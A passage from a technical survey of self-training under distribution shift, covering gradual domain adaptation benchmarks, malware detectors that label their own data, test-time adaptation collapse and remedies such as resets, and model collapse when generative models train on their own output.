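Scores on these datasets have risen since. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the jump from one domain to the next with a gradual handover. Their method, STDW, trains on batches from two neighbouring domains at once and minimises

(1 − ϱ) · loss on the old domain + ϱ · loss on the new domain,

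while ϱ rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The model also renews its pseudo-labels batch by batch, instead of labelling a whole domain in one pass. The labels in both terms are the model's own, so the old domain slows the change but does not supply outside information.

Flow-based methods instead learn how to move examples smoothly from one domain to the next. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, move the labelled source examples a little closer to the target at each step and train the classifier on the moved examples. Each example keeps its original human label, so the classifier does not have to learn from its own guesses. But if the learned map moves some 4s to where the target's 9s lie, their labels become wrong.

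*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowGDA, which learns such movements between real neighbouring domains in the network's internal representation of the data. It also moves labelled source examples along the path and penalises the model if a frozen source classifier misclassifies them. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the digits and by 2.8 on both the portraits and Cover Type.

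| | Rotated digits | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training, as given in both papers | 83.8% | 82.6% | 73.5% |
| STDW | 97.6% | 87.1% | 74.2% |
| FlowGDA | 97.0% | 87.6% | 76.1% |

The comparison on the digits is unfair. STDW's digits rotate only to 45 degrees, but the figures of 83.8% and 82.6% for gradual self-training match those from Kumar and colleagues' ablation, where the digits rotated to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training did better on both datasets in their main experiment.

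Much of STDW's score on the digits also comes from the intermediate data. With only the source and target, it reached 81.5% to 83.6%. Adding one real intermediate domain raised this to 95.9%, even with no extra weighting steps. On the portraits, raising ϱ gradually was only 0.6 points better than holding it at 0.5.

Chen and colleagues ran a range of methods on one shared set of precomputed features, and the scores came out very differently.

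| | Digits, 45 degrees | Digits, 60 degrees | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.4% | 36.8% | 71.2% |
| Gradual self-training | 59.2% | 39.9% | 76.1% |
| STDW | 60.3% | 43.9% | 84.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 72.1% | 51.0% | 86.4% |

STDW scores 97.6% in one paper and 60.3% in another on digits that rotate by 45 degrees. The second score is probably lower because fixed features prevent the network from relearning how to recognize tilted digits. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore of little use for comparing methods unless the methods ran under the same conditions.

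The benchmarks are also narrow. Researchers create the drift in both digit datasets with a formula, and in Cover Type by sorting a table. Only the portraits changed over time, and the best score on them has risen from 83.8% in 2020 to 87.6% in 2026. According to Huang and colleagues, FlowGDA needs intermediate domains in a meaningful order and classes whose meaning stays largely the same. Chen and colleagues adopt the field's standard assumptions and do not address when those assumptions hold in practice.

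### Malware that changes to avoid detection

Malware detection is a harder test because the people who write malware change it to escape the classifier. True labels also arrive late, since analysts cannot keep up with the number of new files. *ADAPT* tests monthly self-training on Android, Windows and PDF files. The longest of its five datasets, APIGraph, has labelled Android apps from 2012 and test data from July 2013 to the end of 2018.

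The table compares three versions of each of two kinds of classifier on APIGraph. One version never updates, one updates on its own labels with the ADAPT method, and one updates on the true labels. The F1 score combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that the classifier flags. It reaches 100% only if both shares are 100%.

| | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
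|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, never updated | 57.0% | 49.9% | 1.67% |
| Neural network, own labels | 76.8% | 29.4% | 0.81% |
| Neural network, true labels | 89.0% | 14.4% | 0.45% |
| Decision trees, never updated | 66.5% | 42.7% | 0.97% |
| Decision trees, own labels | 73.2% | 22.2% | 2.26% |
| Decision trees, true labels | 85.5% | 17.6% | 0.67% |

Self-labelling closed about three fifths of the gap to true labels for the neural network and about a third for the decision trees. These fractions are rough because the version with true labels did not use ADAPT's other training techniques. Datasets with little drift left little room for improvement. On one of the Windows datasets, decision trees that never updated already had an F1 score of 99.2%, and ADAPT raised it to 99.6%.

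Malware changes more than harmless apps do, so the classifiers are less confident about it. A single high confidence threshold would keep most of the new malware out of the training data, and the model would never learn to recognise it. ADAPT therefore uses a separate threshold for each class and adjusts it every month towards the model's average confidence in that class. For the decision trees, the starting thresholds on APIGraph were 0.97 for harmless apps and 0.70 for malware.

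As a result, little malware enters the training data labelled as harmless, but many harmless apps enter it labelled as malware, and this gets worse after about four years. Because of these errors, the decision trees' rate of false alarms more than doubled. The reasoning for accepting more false alarms is that developers of harmless apps have no motive to disguise them, whereas malware often imitates harmless software. A wrong "harmless" label could therefore teach the classifier to let a whole new family of malware through.

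Earlier systems did worse. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that relied entirely on its own labels after its initial training, looked successful at first, but its accuracy collapsed suddenly when a later study tested it with a realistic proportion of malware. This failure is called self-poisoning. An improved version still deteriorated quickly when it had only pseudo-labels. In ADAPT's tests on APIGraph, that version had an F1 score of 42.3%, lower than either classifier in the table scored without any updates. On the other Windows dataset, an adaptive random forest (another classifier made of decision trees) eventually flagged 91.8% of harmless files as malware.

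ADAPT adds the original labelled data back to its training set every month, whereas these two methods don't keep it. That probably helps, but the methods differ in too many other ways to give it all the credit. ADAPT also blends pairs of examples and their labels in training. This makes the model less overconfident, so fewer mistakes get past its thresholds. The researchers also chose the thresholds and other settings using labelled data from the six months after the training year, so they had checked how the system coped with the start of the drift before it went on to label its own data.

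A few human labels helped a great deal. In a separate experiment, analysts labelled 50 apps a month, roughly 2% of the monthly total on APIGraph. Decision trees on that dataset reached an F1 score of 79.2% when the 50 were chosen at random and 88.7% when they were the apps the model was least certain about. Adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels for the remaining apps raised the second score to 89.4%. On a second Android dataset, the corresponding scores were 62.5%, 81.3% and 81.7%. Self-labelling added less than a point on either dataset once analysts had labelled the most uncertain apps. But it changed the balance of errors on APIGraph, where the share of malware missed fell from 15.8% to 9.6% and the false alarm rate rose from 0.36% to 0.79%.

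### Labels that something else can check

*MAST* (Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels in a similar way for wildlife monitoring, training a detector to find animal sounds in recordings from a rainforest in Indonesia. Experts had marked the sounds in 24 hours of audio from one site, and about 660 more hours were unlabelled. In each round of self-training, the detector trains on its own labels for the unlabelled audio, then retrains on the experts' labels.

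The change here is a jump to other days and sites, not a slow drift. Self-training raised the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.56 on recordings from other days at the same site. The detector found 46% of the animal sounds instead of 30%, but also made somewhat more false detections. On held-out recordings from the original day, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.73, even though each round ended with a return to human labels from that day. On a second dataset, of birds in Spain, self-training improved both scores.

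Brain-computer interfaces come closer to the ideal case of continuous drift. An implant records brain signals, and a decoder turns them into text. The signals change over days, so the user normally has to stop and recalibrate the decoder with a task such as copying known sentences. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) removes this interruption for a participant who writes by imagining or attempting handwriting movements. A language model corrects the decoder's output, and the decoder then trains on the corrected text as if it were what the person had meant to write.

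One clinical trial participant used this method, called CORP, in a test over 403 days. Decoding accuracy held steady at 93.84%, significantly better than the other methods compared. At the time, the test was the longest demonstration of a stable implanted interface in a human.

A language model helps keep the labels accurate by correcting the decoder's output before the decoder trains on it. Suppose the signals for "n" have drifted towards those for "m", and the decoder produces "I wamt water". The language model changes this to "I want water", so the decoder trains on the new signal with the right letter. Spelling and grammar do not drift with the electrodes, so the correction remains useful however far the signals have moved, as long as the decoder still gets most letters right. But if the decoder turns "now" into "mow" in a sentence where both make sense, the language model may leave the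 mistake in place. The result also comes from one person, so it does not show how often other users would run into such errors.

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, had no such independent check on most of what it learned. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started it in 2010 to collect facts from the web continuously. For each category, such as cities or baked goods, it began with a few examples, learned which phrases tend to surround them, and used those phrases to find more members. It then learned more phrases from the new members. This is Yarowsky's procedure on a much larger scale, and it has the same weakness. A wrong member can bring in wrong phrases, which bring in more wrong members, until the category no longer means what it did at the start. Researchers call this semantic drift, and it can happen even if the web does not change.

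In the best-known case, NELL classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It had processed the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it processed "I deleted my files", it labelled files as probable baked goods too. NELL learned many categories together, applied rules that some of them could not overlap, and compared the results of several extraction methods. These checks blocked many errors but missed any that were consistent with all of them. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, eventually removed the cookie error by hand and had NELL relearn the category, and the team began to review its other categories regularly.

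## What happens when a model never stops adapting?

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model can update itself on every batch of inputs for as long as it runs. It usually has no access to its original training data and never gets a true label. A system that processes 7.5 million images in batches of 64 makes about 117,000 updates, compared with 21 rounds in the rotated-digit experiment. Over that many updates, harm too small to notice in any one of them can add up.

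### Training for confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced one of the simplest methods. Tent trains a classifier to make confident predictions. It measures doubt by entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c. With two classes, an 80:20 prediction has an entropy of 0.50, a 95:5 prediction 0.20, and a certain one 0.

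Tent rescales the network's internal signals using each batch's own averages and spreads instead of those from the source data. The network makes its predictions, and one training step then lowers their average entropy. This step changes only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters, and it affects predictions from the next batch on.

Entropy is the penalty for a prediction that serves as its own soft label. A soft label that stays fixed may leave the model as it is. Here the label moves with the prediction, so more confidence always means a lower penalty. In the two-class case, let z be the log-odds of one class and p its probability. A small training step on z alone would change it in proportion to

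z · p · (1 − p).

This has the same sign as z, so the step strengthens whichever answer the model already rates more likely, right or wrong. The step is close to zero at p = 0.51, largest at about 0.82 and small again near 1, so a fairly confident mistake has more influence than a doubtful one.

The method can still work, because confident predictions are right more often than doubtful ones. ImageNet-C is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Tent had an error of 44.0% on it, compared with 49.9% for rescaling the signals without any training. However, the model in this test was reset to its source weights before each new corruption.

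### How one class absorbs the others

Suppose that fog makes a few horses look like deer. The model labels them "deer", and the next update makes it more confident in that label. The update changes parameters that all images share, so the boundary between the classes moves, and the model now also labels as "deer" some horses that it used to recognise. In the next batch, these new errors help push the boundary further. The entropy penalty doesn't counteract this, since a model that labels every image "deer" with certainty has an entropy of zero.

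In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent through all 15 corruptions without resetting it, on small images in 100 classes. Its error was 37.2% on the first corruption and 90.4% on the last, compared with 41.2% for the unadapted model on that last corruption.

Their own method, CoTTA, addresses two problems separately. Wrong pseudo-labels cause errors to accumulate, and long training makes the model forget what it learned from the source data. Against wrong labels, CoTTA uses an averaged teacher like that of Pandey and colleagues, which keeps a fraction α of its own weights at each update and takes the rest from the student, so any single bad update has less effect. If the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, which suggests the image is far from the source domain, the teacher also averages its predictions over 32 randomly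 altered copies. This reduces mistakes caused by accidental details of one view.

To limit forgetting, CoTTA resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their source values after every update. In these experiments, each weight has a 1% chance of being reset at each update, so it drifts for 100 updates on average before it is reset. The table shows the error on images in ten classes, again with 15 severe corruptions one after another.

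| | Error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% |
| Rescaled signals only | 20.4% |
| Tent, no restarts | 20.7% |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher only | 18.3% |
| CoTTA, with altered copies | 17.4% |
| CoTTA, with random restoration as well | 16.2% |

In another test, each corruption grew from mild to severe and faded again before the next one began. This was easier for the unadapted model, which had an error of 24.8%, but Tent's error rose to 30.7%. CoTTA's was 10.4%. Tent probably did worse because the stream was longer. It passed through nine severity settings per corruption instead of one, which gave Tent many more updates and so more chances to go wrong. Small steps make it easier for a model to label the next domain, but they also add rounds of training on its own labels.

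### Collapse in a model with two clusters

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, study collapse in a much simpler classifier. The data are points on a line, half of them negatives centred at μ₀ = 0 and half positives centred at μ₁ = 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model keeps an estimate of each cluster's centre and spread, and it gives a new point the label of the cluster that makes the point more likely. It then updates the negative centre m₀ by

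m₀ ← (1 − α) · m₀ + α · (average of the points just labelled negative),

and treats the positive centre and the spreads in the same way. Here α is the weight on the new data, which is 0.05 in the simulation.

Let ε be the share of "negative" labels that belong to positives, p₀ the true share of negatives, and d the expected distance from m₀ to the true positive centre. Hoang and colleagues prove that in one step

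change in d ≤ α · p₀ · ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − d/(1 − ε) ).

The negative centre must therefore move towards the positives whenever ε is above 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|. At the start d is 2, so any ε above zero is enough. If ε stayed at 0.1, movement would be guaranteed only until d fell to 1.8, a tenth of the way across, so a constant error rate only displaces the cluster. A full collapse requires ε to keep rising, which can happen because the displaced and widened cluster captures more positives. The process ends when the model labels every point negative and ε equals the share of positives, one half. The negative cluster then covers all the data, with centre 1 and variance 2.

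In the simulation, 6,000 points arrive in batches of ten, and at each step Hoang and colleagues flip 10% of the correct positive labels to negative. Because the clusters overlap, about 16% of the negative labels would be wrong at the start even without the flips, which raise that share to about 22%. Since the flips all favour the negative class, the model labels more and more points negative until the two clusters merge, as the theory predicts. Without the flips, the model stays stable despite the 16%, because its mistakes are symmetrical and each cluster loses about as many points as it gains.

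The simulation adds these one-sided errors by hand, so it cannot show that real streams produce them, but the experiments on images suggest that they do. Hoang and colleagues ran a sequence of corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together, as they might in front of a real camera. The error of RoTTA, an averaged-teacher method designed for such streams, rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, and first exceeded the unadapted model's error on the seventh. By the end, RoTTA labelled almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". Classes that the source model represented similarly were more likely to merge, which fits the role of the distance between centres in the theory.

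Their remedy, PeTTA, tracks how far the average internal representation of each class has moved from its source position. As the distance grows, it pulls the model harder towards the source and slows the teacher's updates. PeTTA's error on the same stream was 24.3% on the first pass and 23.0% on the last.

### A test long enough to show the damage

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built the Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark to test how well adaptation works over 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions, and from one image to the next, one fades while the other grows. *RDumb* defines a model as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model.

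One of the methods they tested was EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022). EATA also minimises entropy, but it skips images with uncertain predictions and those that resemble earlier ones, and it penalises changes to weights that matter for the source data. The version without this penalty is called ETA. RDumb is ETA with all the weights reset to their source values after every 1,000 batches.

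The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole stream. The short test, the usual one at the time, has 750,000 images and changes abruptly from one corruption to the next.

| | Short test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Rescaled signals only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
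| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The short test was misleading about several methods because it showed the early gains from fast adaptation but ended too soon to show the later harm. CoTTA was almost twice as accurate as the unadapted model on the short test, but it was less accurate than that model on every level of CCC, and less than half as accurate on the easy and medium levels. ETA scored two points higher than EATA on the short test, which made the penalty look harmful. On the medium level of CCC, however, ETA was almost never right, while EATA was right about a third of the time.

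Apart from RDumb, EATA was the only method in this table that trained on its own predictions and avoided collapse. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA also fell below the unadapted model on the medium level, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%. RDumb scored 50.2%.

Resets work so well because ETA adapts quickly. On a new corruption, its accuracy peaked after about 200 batches and then fell more slowly than it had risen. In a separate test to choose the reset interval, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resetting very often leaves too little time to adapt, but the choice between the longer intervals made little difference in this test.

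### An averaged teacher delays the collapse

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* why CoTTA's averaged teacher cannot keep the labels reliable indefinitely. After n updates, the source weights make up a share αⁿ of the teacher, and past students supply the rest. With the usual α of 0.999, the source share is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher has picked up the students' mistakes, and its labels pass them on to the next student.

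Sójka and colleagues therefore set α to 1, which freezes the teacher at its source weights. The student still learns because it is trained to match the teacher's answer on a differently altered version of the same image. The teacher's labels are still often wrong, but the student's mistakes no longer make them worse, which removes the feedback in the earlier error recursion. They tested this with CoTTA's training loss alone, without its random restoration.

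| | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

They also tried both kinds of teacher in four complete methods, on five long streams and with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended up at least a point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 cases with averaged teachers and in 3 of 40 with frozen teachers.

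A frozen teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, the complete CoTTA method reached 52.8% accuracy with its averaged teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. With batches of 10 images instead of 64, accuracy fell to 3.8% with the averaged teacher and 27.6% with the frozen one. The better choice thus depends on batch size and on how long the system will run, which its operator may not know in advance.

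The problem also occurs with text. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of successive text domains for tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. All the earlier methods they compared lost performance as the domains changed. Their method updates the teacher toward the student faster when the text has changed more, and randomly resets some of the teacher's weights to their source values.

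### Resetting only when and where it is needed

A fixed schedule may reset a healthy model, or leave a failing one running for hundreds of batches. The size of the weights is a poor warning sign, because Press and colleagues found that it exploded only after accuracy had already collapsed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor how strongly the predictions in a batch concentrate on a few classes. They average the model's scores over the batch, turn the average into probabilities and compute

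C = Σ p(c) · log p(c),

which is entropy with the sign reversed. A higher C means less variety. The system resets when C rises above its own running average, so a stream that always contains few classes does not by itself keep setting off resets.

The size of the excess determines how much of the network to reset, starting with the layers nearest the output. Earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt these layers first. After a reset, a penalty pulls important weights back towards an average of their earlier adapted values.

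Lim and colleagues added this scheme to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the source weights. On the hard level of CCC, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% alone, 15.4% with RDumb's periodic resets and 22.2% with the new scheme. On the easy level, the figures were 49.9%, 49.7% and 51.4%, so the scheme helped most where collapse was a serious risk. In a smaller test on the hard level, accuracy was 21.4% with the complete scheme, but fell to 17.2% with resets at fixed intervals and to 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network.

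These papers report conflicting results for the older remedies. On CCC streams where the unadapted model is right about 17% of the time, PeTTA's accuracy is 36% in Hoang and colleagues' tests, 23% in Lim and colleagues' and 13% in Sójka and colleagues'. RDumb's is 25%, 39% and 37% respectively, so PeTTA does better only in Hoang and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. At the shorter interval, RDumb would hardly have time to adapt.

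### Controlling how often each class appears

If collapse means that a few classes dominate the predictions, one can also control the class frequencies directly. *Less is More* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives each class its own confidence threshold, which starts low and follows the model's confidence in that class, and adds a penalty that encourages varied predictions. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) rescales the labels themselves. Its method, SCALAR, keeps a window of recent predictions, typically 1,024, and adjusts them until each class receives roughly its target share of the total probability. By default, this share is the same for every class.

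In a two-class example, "deer" has received 70% of the probability in the window and "horse" 30%. SCALAR multiplies the deer probabilities by 0.5/0.7 and the horse probabilities by 0.5/0.3, then rescales each prediction to add up to 1. An uncertain prediction of 55% deer becomes 34% deer, while a confident 95% becomes 89%. The method repeats these two steps a few times, and the student trains on a mixture of the original and adjusted labels. The correction mostly changes the labels of uncertain images, which the model would otherwise be quickest to assign to a dominant class.

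Amar and Lindenbaum tested EATA on streams in which some classes were far more common than others and the common classes kept changing. At a learning rate chosen for stability, EATA never collapsed, and SCALAR lowered its average error only from 50.8% to 49.6%. At a learning rate 60 times as high, EATA collapsed in 4 of 8 runs. With SCALAR it collapsed in none, and the average error fell from 77.0% to 57.0%. The researchers had switched off EATA's penalty on weight changes in all of these runs, so the results show that its selection of images is not enough to prevent collapse at the higher rate, but not how the complete method would have done.

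Their results also show how misleading a model's confidence can become. In another aggressive setting, an averaged-teacher method collapsed in two of three runs, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 73 percentage points, compared with 7 points for SCALAR.

SCALAR assumes that all classes occur equally often. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes occurred, EATA at a low learning rate adapted to them and lowered its error from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes. With SCALAR, the error fell only to 48.7%, because the method kept assigning probability to absent classes. Giving SCALAR the true frequencies lowered the error to 42.6%, but a deployed system would have to get those frequencies from an outside source.

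### What a reset throws away

A full reset removes both the accumulated errors and everything the model has learned about the current domain. RDumb needs about 200 of every 1,000 batches to recover its best accuracy, and earlier exposure to a domain doesn't help it. When Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four corruptions 20 times, ROID with periodic full resets had an accuracy of 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With their selective resets, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. Anyone who trains a language model in rounds must similarly choose whether to restart from the original weights or continue from the latest ones.

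The harm done by a reset also depends on the direction of the drift. Press and colleagues chose the corruptions in CCC so that the unadapted model's accuracy stays constant. The source weights are therefore about as good a starting point after seven million images as they were at the beginning, which favours resets. The rotating digits, however, move further from the source with every step. Gradual self-training kept up with them by carrying each small adjustment into the next round. A late reset would discard all of these adjustments, and self-training cannot make up the whole distance in one jump.

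## What changes when the model also writes the data?

A generative model that trains only on its own output gets no new inputs from the world, so the loop itself makes the data drift. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the resulting loss of accuracy or diversity. The best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), describes an early and a late stage. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that has little in common with the original, often with far less variety.

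Model collapse has been traced to three kinds of error. Statistical error arises because every training set is a finite sample, and it vanishes as the sample grows. Expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the data, as a single bell curve cannot fit data with two peaks, however much data there is. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best model even with unlimited data.

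Expressivity error on its own does damage only once. After the first bad fit, the data come from a single bell curve, which the next bell curve can match exactly. Statistical error recurs because every generation draws a new finite sample, and Shumailov and colleagues consider it the main cause.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, then had it write the training data for the model after it.

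Fine-tuning a language model on real text lowered its perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity on real text rose again by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original text stayed in every training set, the damage was minor, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

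Given a prompt about English parish churches, the first model wrote muddled sentences about church architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the text became less varied, and more of it was text to which the original model assigned high probability. The later models also made new errors, writing some text that the original model would almost never have produced.

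Two details of the design limit how far this result generalises. Every generation wrote its continuations from blocks of real text, so real data still entered the loop, which probably slowed the decline. The models also wrote by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This favours common wording in every round, adding a systematic bias to the random losses.

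### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest generative model is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ². Draw n numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from that one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood fit uses the average m of the numbers as its mean and

v = (1/n) · Σ(x − m)²

as its variance. This v tends to be too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

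Σ(x − μ)² = Σ(x − m)² + n(m − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of nσ², and the last term has an expected value of σ². The expected value of v is therefore (1 − 1/n)σ², and after t rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · original variance.

With 100 samples a round, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. The mean also moves at random, because each generation's mean is set to the average of the last sample. Its expected squared distance from the original mean equals the variance lost so far, so after 100 rounds it has typically moved by 0.8 of an original standard deviation. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the same relation between lost variance and the mean's movement holds when old data stay in the training set.

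The variance in a typical run falls below the average across runs, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few runs with large factors raise the average. In the example, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 13% of the original. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the average variance stays constant. The median still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of this version tends to zero with probability 1.

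Results about averages can fail to reveal a collapse that happens in nearly every run. The thesis *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens earlier results for normal distributions and linear regression from convergence on average to convergence in almost every run. The model collapses unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stay in use.

The speed depends on the sample size. With 10,000 samples a round, the expected variance falls by only 1% in 100 rounds.

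### Why rare cases go first

As a bell curve narrows, values far from the centre become rare much faster than values closer in. Suppose the variance has fallen to 37% of the original and the centre has not moved. Values more than one original standard deviation from the centre fall from 32% of the data to 10%. Values more than three away fall from one in 370 draws to about one in 1.4 million.

For words, the loss can be complete. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M generated tokens:

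(1 − p)ᴹ.

A word that makes up 1% of the text is missing from about one in 23,000 batches of 1,000 tokens. A word that makes up 0.1% is missing from more than a third of them. If the next model gives words missing from its batch a probability of zero, those words never return.

In this process, a rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, and only chance moves its actual frequency up or down. Population geneticists call this Wright–Fisher drift, in which rare gene variants can die out in a finite population even when they are harmless. If each batch of data replaces the last, one word eventually makes up all the text. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the one that survives equals its original frequency, so a word that starts at 0.1% of the text has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

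Practical language models give every word at least a small probability, so words are less likely to disappear entirely. Riis argues that longer patterns then degrade first. Riis ran the loop for ten generations on a model that predicts each word of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction from the two words before it. As rare three-word sequences vanished, the model had to rely on shorter contexts more often. Its prose became more generic as it lost distinctive phrases, even though the individual words might survive.

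### Replacing old data or keeping it

The derivation above assumes that every generation discards all earlier data. In practice, old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement with accumulation, in which each generation trains on the original data and all the generated data so far.

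They analyse linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. The first model fits T real examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². Each model then labels the same T inputs for the next one, with new noise of the same size. If the new labels replace the old ones, the expected squared error after n fits is

n · σ²d/(T − d − 1).

It grows in proportion to n because every round adds an equal dose of noise and nothing removes the earlier doses. If the data accumulate, the error is

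(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1).

The n-th batch makes up 1/n of the pool, so its noise moves the weights by only 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds follow.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The third column covers a case between the two, in which each generation replaces the old data with a new set as large as the accumulated pool would be. The last column follows from the same model if every new label is real.

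| Fits | Replacement | Replacement with growing sets | Accumulation | Accumulation of real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Larger datasets alone therefore do not prevent collapse. When the datasets grow but contain only generated data, the error still increases without limit, though only as fast as log n.

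Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same ordering in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on short children's stories. Replacement raised the error on test stories with every generation, and by the eighth, a 125-million-parameter model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". Using a larger set of generated stories each generation slowed the decline. Accumulation kept the error steady or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data also came from models.

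The pattern was less consistent for other kinds of data. When a model of molecular shapes trained on replaced data, most of the damage came in the first generated round. An image model trained on accumulated photographs of faces still got worse, though much more slowly than under replacement, and its faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Martínez and colleagues, in which a different kind of image model, trained on much less data, deteriorated quickly even under accumulation.

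### Is a bounded error good enough?

Researchers disagree about how conclusive these results are, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word to mean error that grows without limit. They note that others use it to mean convergence on a few kinds of output, a loss of all structure, or a build-up of artefacts from earlier models. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) is about the competing definitions.

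A stricter standard compares the model with what real data would have achieved. After 100 fits, the accumulating model in the table has an error of 1.63, whereas the same amount of real data would have reduced it to 0.01. By this standard, the generated data did not help and did a little harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) take a similarly strict view in *Strong Model Collapse*. According to a summary of their theory by Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) in *SIGMA*, the degradation can persist indefinitely even when a constant fraction of the data is real.

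The guarantees for accumulation also have conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the guarantees to maximum-likelihood models in general. But according to Turgeman and Tirer, the paper's bound for a fixed sample size holds only up to a certain number of rounds, and its setup adds no new real data after the start.

Others think collapse is too slow to matter much. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, attribute this view to Kazdan and colleagues and to Schaeffer and colleagues, who note that variance becomes negligible only after an extremely large number of rounds. The Gaussian example supports them, since variance shrinks very slowly with 10,000 samples a round. Kazdan and colleagues also study a compromise in which old data stay available but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the pool, so that the compute needed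 for training does not keep rising.

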